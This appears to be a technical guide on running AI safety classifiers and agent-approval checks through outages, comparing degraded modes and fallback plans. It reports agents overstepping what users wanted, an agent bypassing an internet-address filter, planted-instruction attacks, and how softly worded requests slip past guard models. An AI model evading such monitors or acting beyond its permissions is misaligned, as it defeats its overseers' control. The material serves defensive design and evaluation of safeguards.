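If Sonnet 5 isn't available from the user's provider, Claude Code usually runs the classifier on the session's model. The classifier then has different instructions from the agent but may miss the same problems.

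The subagent row is the only one where Claude Code lets something through. A subagent is a second agent that takes on part of a task. The classifier checks its assignment before it starts, each action it takes, and its finished work. If the classifier flags the finished work, or a separate filter refuses the review, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top of the subagent's report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report carries a milder note to verify the work before acting on it. Delivering the report is reasonable, since the actions have already run and each went through the usual steps. But a subagent can pick up planted instructions from something it read and pass them on in its report.

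### Blocks count separately from missing verdicts

A genuine block means the classifier judged the action unsafe. If the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action.

Repeated blocks are unlikely to be chance errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If such errors were independent, three actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million sequences, and a session would need about 5,000 checked actions to collect 20 wrong blocks. When a session reaches either limit, therefore, either the agent keeps trying to do something unsafe, or the classifier doesn't know that a company server is trusted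 and misjudges every action that touches it.

Missing verdicts give no information about the agent. If they counted towards the limit of three, the user would have to make every decision after three actions, even in a short outage. The separate limit of ten lets the agent keep working through brief faults.

When a verdict is missing, Claude Code shows the user a dim notice that the action did not run, while a blocked action appears as a denial with the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Users can list blocked actions and mark one to be retried. The list omits actions that Claude Code denied because its own classifier gave no verdict, since there is no judgement to overrule.

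### How other coding agents respond

OpenAI's coding agent Codex relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally write only to the project folder when it runs on the user's own computer, and it has no network access. It must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. The user decides by default, but an optional setting gives the decision to a second model, the reviewer. Codex blocks the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, complete the review, or read the result. The action also doesn't run if the review times out, which Codex reports separately.

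OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex tells its agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After an actual denial, Codex tells the agent to stop pursuing the same result by any workaround. A user can override a single denial, but the retry still goes through the reviewer, so an override doesn't work when the reviewer is down. The user then has to change the setting to take back the approval decisions.

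*Auto Mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a third policy. After two consecutive failed calls to the classifier, Qwen Code asks the user about the next action. The session stays in auto mode, and the failure count resets once the user approves.

| Agent | When no verdict arrives | After repeated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with server review | Denies the action; ends the turn after ten responses in a row | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
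| Codex, with its reviewer | Does not run the action | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Qwen Code | Asks the user after two failures in a row | Asks the user after 3 in a row |

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also depends on a remote classifier to judge commands. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the classifier runs on the company's servers and can read files on the user's machine to do so. If the agent decides a blocked action still makes sense, Cursor asks the user.

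These products can do more during an outage if fewer of their actions need a verdict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. If the reviewer had been down, Codex would still have run 93% of the actions.

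The share of tasks an agent can finish is much smaller than the share of actions it can still take. If the 7.2% of actions that need review were spread evenly, a task of 20 actions would have a 78% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.928²⁰). An agent might write the whole program and then be unable to download the library it needs.

An operator can use fixed rules to reduce the share of agent actions that would stop in an outage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own setup, which allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Only requests to unfamiliar domains need a judgement, so only those would stop. A sandboxed agent can still delete the project folder it is allowed to write to. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, so the user can restore anything already saved in the project's history.

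### Tasks cut off halfway

When an outage begins, some agents will be in the middle of a job. If agents start 6 tasks a minute and each task takes 20 minutes, 120 tasks are in progress at any moment. Suppose one of them is moving customer records to a new database. It has copied the records and deleted half of the originals when the safety service stops returning verdicts. Stopping there may be worse than finishing the job or never starting it.

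Blocking every action also stops the agent from cleaning up after itself. By default, Claude Code's classifier allows the agent to delete the exact computing jobs it started earlier in the session. Those deletions need the classifier's approval, so during an outage the jobs would keep running and costing money. Similarly, an agent that opened a firewall port for a test would be unable to close it. The operator can prepare a few fixed clean-up scripts, have someone review them in advance, and allow them in every mode. The scripts should take no free text from the model, because an attacker could use that text to make them do something else.

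A safe stopping point is a state in which the finished steps are consistent with each other and someone can resume the work later. Agents reach such points more often if the operator designs the work to include them. The agent can work on a copy and replace the original in one final step, so that an interruption leaves the original intact. It can also put irreversible steps last and save its progress after each step, noting what it did and what it planned next, so that a person or another agent can resume without guessing.

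Before a risky sequence of actions begins, the software can request verdicts from the safety service for every step and start only when it has them all. This requires knowing the steps in advance, because a verdict covers only the exact action that the service judged. If the fourth command depends on what the third one returns, the operator can check only whether the circuit breaker has been closed for several minutes before the sequence starts.

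A half-finished task, like a queued job, needs fresh data once the service returns, because continuing with the old steps could undo a repair someone made by hand.

### Runs with nobody to ask

Many agents run at night or as part of an automated process, when no user is there to answer a question. In Claude Code's mode for such runs, the run ends with an error if the server returns no verdict for ten responses in a row. If the conversation becomes too long to check, Claude Code usually skips the action and continues the run, but a subagent working in the background may stop with an error instead.

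Anthropic has changed how it handles repeated blocks in these runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes ending the process when the classifier reaches its limit of blocks, but in the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action. Continuing saves the rest of the night's work, but it gives a misbehaving agent more attempts, and the result may look complete when it isn't. The same is true of missing verdicts below the limit of ten. An operator should have its software begin the result with a list of every action that didn't run.

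When an agent tries to delete an especially important folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and waits two minutes for an answer. If nobody answers, it denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered questions, it denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message. This rule suits any agent whose user may or may not be at the keyboard, since it lets a person decide without stalling the work.

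Deciding in advance which actions to allow is more predictable. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies any action that would otherwise require asking the user, and runs only actions the user has already approved and harmless ones such as reading project files. Codex can do something similar when the user combines a read-only sandbox with a setting that turns off questions. Neither setup waits for a classifier or a person, so an outage of the safety service doesn't change what the agent can do. The drawback is that the agent is just as restricted when the service is working.

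### Approval by a person

When a user is present, the software can ask them to approve each unchecked action. A coding agent's user is better placed to do this than the hired reviewers considered earlier, because the user knows the task's purpose and answers only one agent's questions. But the evidence suggests that people miss most dangerous commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare their approval decisions with those of auto mode's classifier. The testers did coding work in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval question changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. They caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

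The classifier blocked 800 commands that the human tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The classifier and the tester both missed the same 110. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more questions. At OpenAI's illustrative ratio of 720 reviews to 10,000 actions, an agent would ask 50 questions in about 700 actions.

If the classifier failed and each of these commands went to a tester instead, 910 would run, compared with 116 when the classifier is working and none if the software denied them all. Asking the user when the classifier returns no verdict, as Qwen Code does, therefore lets work continue but loses most of the classifier's protection.

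Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made the product the default, so an independent replication would be useful. The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic reports that in real use people approve 97% of these requests, but most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

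In another analysis, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. By the model's grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so the modes may not account for the whole difference.

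The classifier misses a good deal too. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it let through 17% (about 9) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. These figures come from a version running on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. In later tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, changes to the classifier cut its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says this isn't the rate on real traffic.

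OpenAI's reviewer did about as well in OpenAI's own tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that it stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Neither company compared its classifier with careful experts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

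Anthropic's classifier has a fast stage that gives a yes-or-no answer and a slower stage that reasons. Alone, the fast stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about twenty times as many as both stages together. An operator with a similar design could also fall back on the fast stage when the slow one times out. It would wrongly block more actions but let fewer dangerous ones through than both stages together.

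If the operator does ask people, it should ask rarely and about things that matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of single actions, so they seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, though plans may also need more correction. During an outage, the software could show one plan with its irreversible steps marked instead of a dozen separate commands. It should state with each question that the automatic check did not run, because the user may otherwise assume that something has already screened the command.

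When a user switches Claude Code from auto mode to manual approval during an outage, the most powerful commands may run with no classifier and without asking the user. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are too broad, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Claude Code restores those rules when the user leaves auto mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover any Python or Node command. Deleting the broad rules before switching avoids the problem.

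### A pause across a whole company

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted tool use on a much larger scale. The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026) reports that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the reported pause was broader than the pause in training that most headlines described. According to this report, an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer.

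OpenAI paused training because it judged its safeguards inadequate, not because a safety service had gone down. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Unlike an outage, which ends when the probes succeed, a pause like this ends only when somebody decides that the new safeguards are good enough. An operator that already has a switch for turning off tools can use it in both situations, provided that staff can operate it by hand even when every safety service is reporting that it works.

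## Comparing and combining the modes

Turning off an assistant's tools stops it from taking harmful actions but not from writing harmful text, and every other degraded mode also leaves a gap. An operator therefore has to compare the modes on the same traffic, combine them so that one covers what another misses, and decide beforehand how long each may run.

### The modes side by side

The table applies each mode to the example assistant's 30-minute outage, with 900 harmful and 179,100 legitimate requests. Figures marked "assumed" are invented, and those marked "estimated" come from the bell-curve model of the small guard model.

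| Mode | Harmful requests stopped | Served share | Added delay | Functions lost | What the mode depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 0 | 100% | None | None | Nothing |
| Fail closed | 900 | 0% | None | All | Nothing |
| Short keyword list, rest allowed | 288 | 98% | Milliseconds | None | A current list on the assistant's servers |
| Stored verdicts, rest refused | Nearly all | 20% (assumed) | Milliseconds | Anything new or unusual | The verdict store |
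| Small guard model, 1% setting | 536 (estimated) | 99% | 0.03 to 0.5 seconds | None, but pictures go unchecked | Spare GPUs and a loaded model |
| Small guard model, 9% setting | 801 (estimated) | 91% | 0.03 to 0.5 seconds | None, but pictures go unchecked | Spare GPUs and a loaded model |
| Image generation off | 270 (assumed) | 95% (assumed) | None | Pictures | A switch in the assistant |
| Menu and approved pages | 900 | 60% (assumed) | Milliseconds | Free conversation | A local copy of the pages |
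| Weaker model | 0, but some answers do less harm | 100% | Varies | Hard tasks | A second model with room for all traffic |
| Queue, two-minute expiry | 894 | 7% | Up to two minutes | Live chat | Storage, and the service's recovery |
| Late screening | 0 before the user reads the answer | 100% | None | None | Storage, and the service's recovery |
| All tools off | Harmful tool calls only | 70% (assumed) | None | Lookups and changes | A switch outside the model's reach |
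| Lookups only | Harmful changes only | 95% (assumed) | None | Changes such as refunds | The same switch, and a sorted list of tools |

The queue row assumes that the recovered service has 90% recall, so the service passes six of the 60 harmful requests still in the queue when it recovers.

The menu serves far more people than the queue and lets no harmful request reach the model, but its 60% figure applies only to an assistant with a narrow purpose, such as the shop's. A general chatbot has no such menu, so its operator has to choose among modes that let some harmful requests through. The two tool modes prevent a different kind of harm, so an operator adds both to a text mode.

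### Harmful answers in a 30-minute outage

A harmful request does harm only if the model answers it. Let *N* be the number of requests, *h* the harmful share, *r* the check's recall, *f* its false-positive rate, and *m* the share of harmful requests that the model refuses unaided. Then:

```
harmful answers            = N × h × (1 − r) × (1 − m)
legitimate requests refused = N × (1 − h) × f
```

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports a measurement of *m*, based on sending 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times each. With plain wording, neither softened nor blunt, the model complied at least once with 71 of them, or 11%, so *m* is 89%. The 11% is a cautious figure, because a request sent once would succeed less often than one sent eight times. At that rate, the model would answer 99 of the example assistant's 900 harmful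 requests without any check.

| Mode | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful answers | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 0% | 0% | 99 | 0 |
| Short keyword list | 32% | 1.7% | 67 | about 3,000 |
| Small guard model, 1% setting | 60% | 1% | 40 | 1,791 |
| Small guard model, 9% setting | 89% | 9% | 11 | 16,119 |
| Safety service working (assumed rates) | 90% | 1% | 10 | 1,791 |
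| Fail closed | 100% | 100% | 0 | 179,100 |

Every stand-in check adds less value when the assistant is already trained to refuse harmful requests. At its 1% setting, the small guard model refuses about 3 legitimate requests for each harmful request it stops, but about 30 for each harmful answer it prevents, because the assistant would have refused most of the harmful requests anyway. Moving to the 9% setting prevents 29 more harmful answers but adds 14,328 refusals, or nearly 500 for each additional harmful answer prevented. The 9% setting makes sense only where a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

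### When the model and the check miss the same requests

The formula multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the check catches equal shares of the requests the model would answer and those it would refuse, but the shares differ. The same researchers set four guard models to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts and measured recall on each group separately. On plainly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 83% of those the model refused and 35% of those it answered.

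The table applies these rates to the example assistant's outage. The model answers 99 of the 900 harmful requests if they are worded plainly, and 473 if they are worded softly, implying the aim without stating it. gpt-oss-safeguard is an open safety model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters.

| Guard model | Plain wording, if independent | Plain wording, as measured | Soft wording, if independent | Soft wording, as measured |
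|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23 | 64 | 402 | 454 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11 | 31 | 284 | 350 |
| WildGuard | 12 | 27 | 218 | 251 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26 | 60 | 194 | 213 |

With plain wording, the calculation that assumes independence gives less than half of the true number of harmful answers for every guard. With soft wording it is closer, but only because the guards miss so many requests overall. Two automatic graders compared each answer with the original request, and both found that the answer was still harmful in 86% of the cases where soft wording had turned a refusal into an answer. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered more of the requests, and every guard again did at least as well on the requests the model refused as on those it answered.

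Nobody has published these figures for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. If its recall drops in the same proportion as the larger version's, it would fall from 60% to 27% on the harmful requests that the assistant would otherwise answer. The example assistant would then give 72 harmful answers instead of 40, and the guard would wrongly refuse about 66 requests for each harmful answer it prevented. A keyword list with the same drop would allow 85 harmful answers, only 14 fewer than with no check.

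The overlap arises because the model and the guards both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. The researchers tested this in Qwen3Guard by measuring the average difference in its internal signals between soft and blunt versions of requests, then adding that difference while it read the soft ones. Its flag rate on requests that the model answers rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. Training can narrow the gap. After the researchers trained the guard on differently worded versions of both harmful and harmless requests, its recall on new softly worded requests rose from 24% to 89%. Its false-positive rate on harmless prompts that contain alarming words also rose, from 0.4% to 9%, but a further change to the training reduced it to about 5%. An operator with its own local guard model can do this training before an outage.

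### Combining two checks

A second check helps only if it catches harmful answers that the first one misses. Suppose the example assistant blocks whatever either the short keyword list or the small guard model flags. If their misses are independent of each other and of the model's refusals, 27 harmful answers get through, compared with 40 for the guard alone. If the list catches nothing that the guard misses, 40 still get through, and the list wrongly refuses about 3,000 requests without stopping any more harmful answers.

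For text, the evidence suggests that different checks tend to miss the same requests. In the same study, 15 of 21 pairs of checks missed requests together more often than chance would predict. The best pair reduced the number of missed harmful requests from 153 to 108, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

For tool calls, the kind of check matters more than the number of checks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of these 560, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. When two judges that each missed 10.5% were combined, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected from independent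 errors.

Yang converts such results into an effective number of independent checks, *n*. If *P* is the share of harmful actions that every check misses and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the two judges, *n* is about 1.3 (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), so the second judge adds about a third of a check. For the rules and the judge, *n* is about 2.1. Pairing judges from different vendors worked no better than pairing judges from the same vendor.

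These numbers have limits that matter during an outage. No attacker was trying to evade the rules, and the statistical tests found no link, which does not prove independence. The default rules also didn't cover cloud services and credentials, and they missed 53% of the 87 harmful actions in Yang's collection that involved them. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of all the harmful actions. Rules are therefore useful alongside a working judge but are a poor replacement for one that has failed. An operator can't evaluate a new rule by its recall alone. One added set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but every additional action it blocked was already caught by at least one judge in each group of three.

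A person is also a weak second check, because people tend to miss the same dangerous commands as the classifier. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

One of Yang's judges often returned "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every review counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. Nobody is there to review overnight runs, so the software has to treat "review" as "block".

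### Which check has failed

An outage rarely removes every check at once, and the right mode depends on what the remaining checks can detect. Suppose the prompt check and the answer check each have 90% recall and make independent errors. In 30 minutes, the example assistant then gives about 1 harmful answer with both checks working, about 10 with either one down, and 99 with both down. The remedy for losing one check depends on which one is down.

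| Lost check | What can still catch the harm | Mode to use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The answer check, except for harm done by tools | Local guard model on prompts; changes off |
| Tool call | Little, because a harmful call can consist of ordinary text | Lookups only, within the customer's own account |
| Tool result | The tool-call check, if it can tell that nobody asked for the action | Stop reading web pages and emails; keep the shop's own database |
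| Answer | The prompt check, if the prompt was the problem | Hold each chunk for a local guard model; pictures off |

The answer check is harder to replace than the prompt check because it finds personal data and copied text in answers to innocent prompts, which no prompt check would flag. Losing the prompt check is less serious for an assistant that only writes text, since the answer check still examines everything the user will read.

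Some checks are missing even when all safety services are available. Google Cloud's Model Armor integration does not support screening prompts or responses that contain uploaded documents such as PDFs. An operator that allows uploads through this integration has to call Model Armor separately or treat every upload as if the prompt check were down.

The risk added by losing a tool-call check depends on the underlying model. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each scenario ten times. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03% succeeded in a mode with full access. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and the average success rate for the latest models without permission checks was 0.09%. These figures don't allow a fair ranking of the products, because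 Anthropic commissioned the test, the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and the test browser lacked the companies' own browser safeguards. Codex's full-access mode also removes more than the reviewer. The differences still show that an operator can't use another assistant's results to estimate the risk of an outage.

### An ordered plan for a general chatbot

Every mode that lets harmful answers through needs a time limit, because the harm grows with the length of the outage. An operator can set the limit by deciding how many harmful answers it will accept in one outage and dividing by their rate. With an invented maximum of 100 harmful answers, and after accounting for the overlap between the checks and the model, the example assistant could fail open for 30 minutes, run on the keyword list for 35, or run on the small guard model for 42. A guard as good as WildGuard would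 extend the limit to about 110 minutes, far more than a longer keyword list would.

The limits for the later steps in this plan are judgements, which an operator should replace with its own estimates.

| Step | Trigger | What the assistant does | Time limit | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | A check misses its deadline | Holds the message and tries once more | One second | Nobody |
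| 2. Stand-in checks | The circuit breaker opens | Runs blocklists and the local guard model on prompts and answers; turns off pictures, uploads and tools that change anything; makes memory read-only; saves exchanges for late screening | 40 minutes | The on-call engineer and a safety lead together, once, for 20 minutes |
| 3. Narrow service | Step 2 expires, or the guard's blocks rise by a quarter for ten minutes | Serves verified accounts only, with a weaker model, short answers and the 9% setting | Two hours | The head of safety, two hours at a time |
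| 4. Fixed text | Step 3 expires, or the local guard model fails | Shows prewritten pages, crisis information and a notice; the model does not run | None | Nobody needs to |

If a time limit expires before anyone acts, the software moves to the next, stricter step. Otherwise, a slow reply from the on-call engineer would let the system continue as it was. Two people sign the extension in step 2 because the on-call engineer is usually responsible for uptime and may therefore favor extending. The request should state the expected number of harmful answers, which is about 48 for a 20-minute extension at 2.4 a minute.

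The trigger in step 3 detects an attack that the clock would miss. In a normal half hour the guard model blocks about 2,330 requests, most of them legitimate. If harmful traffic doubles, it blocks about 540 more, a rise of 23%. A trigger that waited for blocks to double would not fire until harmful traffic reached more than five times its usual level. The example assistant normally has about 780 blocks in ten minutes, and chance changes that by only a few per cent, so a 23% rise is a clear signal.

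A shop should leave out step 3, the narrow service. Assuming half of its customers have verified accounts, that service would answer about 46% of legitimate requests, while the shop's menu and help pages cover 60% with no risk from the model. For a general chatbot, fixed text answers almost nobody, so the narrow service is worth its risk for a while. Either assistant can go straight to the last step if its local checks also fail.

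### An ordered plan for a coding agent

A coding agent can still do useful work while keeping its strictest rule, that no unchecked action runs. Its time limits therefore guard mostly against stale work, tired approvers and impatient users.

| Step | Trigger | What the agent can do | Limit | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny and carry on | One action gets no verdict | Retries it once, then does work that needs no verdict | Ten responses in a row without a verdict | The user, by sending a new message |
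| 2. Second classifier | The first limit runs out | Sends actions to a classifier from a different provider | One hour | The security team |
| 3. Sandbox only | No second classifier answers | Reads files, edits the project, runs commands approved in advance | Four hours | The user |
| 4. One plan for approval | The work cannot go on, and a user is present | Presents the remaining steps together; runs those that someone could undo | Ten approvals in a session | A team lead who is not running the task |
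| 5. Stop | Nobody is present, or a limit runs out | Saves its progress and lists what did not run | Until verdicts return | Nobody |

The first step copies Claude Code, which restarts its count of ten when the user sends another message. Claude Code also offers a partial example of the second step. A setting makes the program send its own classifier requests instead of relying on the server's review, and from version 2.1.302 users can also choose the model that handles them. Both options still depend on the session's provider, so neither is as separate as the plan requires.

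User approval comes late in the sequence and is limited to ten approvals, because Anthropic's testers grew less careful as their sessions went on. At OpenAI's ratio of reviews to actions, ten would cover about 140 actions. Even early in a session, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so deployments, payments and deletions without a backup stay blocked even if the user approves them.

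People will also work around a plan that makes work impossible. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and the company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks altogether. Deny rules still block actions in that mode, so they hold even against a frustrated user during an outage.

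### Common dependencies

Both plans assume that the next step works when the previous one fails. If the main safety service is down 0.1% of the time and its fallback 1%, and the failures are independent, both are down at once 0.001% of the time, or 26 seconds in a 30-day month. If a fifth of the main service's outages also disable the fallback, both are down about 0.02% of the time, or nine minutes a month.

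Engineers call that fifth the beta factor, β, the probability that whatever disabled one part also disables the other. With *p* as the share of time that the main service is down and *q* as the share for the fallback:

both down = β × *p* + (1 − β) × *p* × *q*

| Share of main outages that also take out the fallback | Both down per month, fallback down 1% of the time | Both down per month, fallback down 0.1% of the time |
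|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 5% | 2.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 20% | 9.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| 50% | 21.8 minutes | 21.6 minutes |

When β, the share of main-service outages that also take out the fallback, is 20%, making the fallback ten times more reliable saves 20 seconds a month, while cutting β to 5% saves more than six minutes. Money spent on a better fallback is therefore mostly wasted until the operator has separated it from the main service. Past outages are a weak guide to β, because even if none of the last ten took out the fallback, β could still be as high as 26%.

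| Common dependency | How it disables both checks | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Power or network failure reaches both | Run the fallback where the assistant itself runs |
| Credentials | One expired key or removed role locks out both | Use separate accounts with different expiry dates |
| Configuration updates | One bad release changes both | Update them on different days, and pin the model version |
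| GPU pool | The fallback's load, or the main model's, uses up the capacity | Reserve GPUs for the fallback |
| Gateway or proxy | Every call passes through it | Load the fallback inside the assistant's own program |

It is much safer for a fallback check to share a dependency with the assistant than with the main safety service. A blocklist that runs inside the assistant's program fails when that program fails, but then there are no answers to check. A small guard model on the assistant's GPUs also stops when they lose power, but it is less safe under heavy load, because both models may slow down and the guard may miss its deadline before the assistant stops answering.

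The fault in the credentials row has already disabled one check. An expired login used to stop Claude Code's classifier, and it would also have stopped a second classifier that used the same login. Overload is easier to work around, because Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model and a fallback on a different model can keep answering when the first is at capacity.

A model update can change a check even when the operator changes nothing. Yang requested a judge model by a general name instead of a dated version, and a different version answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had replied. If the main check and the fallback both request a model by such a name, one change at the vendor can alter both.

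A configuration can also disable a backup that appears to be available. Google's platform has built-in safety filters in addition to Model Armor, but it ignores them when a request specifies a Model Armor template. Google Cloud does not say that the filters resume if Model Armor is unreachable, so an operator should assume that neither one checks the request in that case. With project-wide settings instead of a template, both run and the stricter result applies, so the built-in filters still work if Model Armor fails.

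A second vendor's safety service shares the least with the first, but its verdicts may differ enough to disrupt operation. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft's service blocked few harmless prompts but missed most proven jailbreaks. Amazon's had an F1 score of 99.4 on those jailbreaks but blocked about 94% of the role-play instructions, assuming every prompt in that set was harmless. An operator needs new thresholds ready before switching from one service to the other.

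In the Amazon outage of around 2001, a safeguard (the caches) and its backup (direct database queries) failed together. The backup worked until the caches failed and sent it the full load, so separate credentials and regions would not have helped, though reserved capacity might have. No operator appears to have published a comparable account of an AI safety service and its backup, which leaves the beta factor for these systems unmeasured.

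The plan also depends on other services. If the on-call engineer signs in through the login service that has just failed, nobody can manually extend or shorten a step or turn off the tools. The operator should keep the plan, the phone numbers and one emergency account outside the systems the plan covers.
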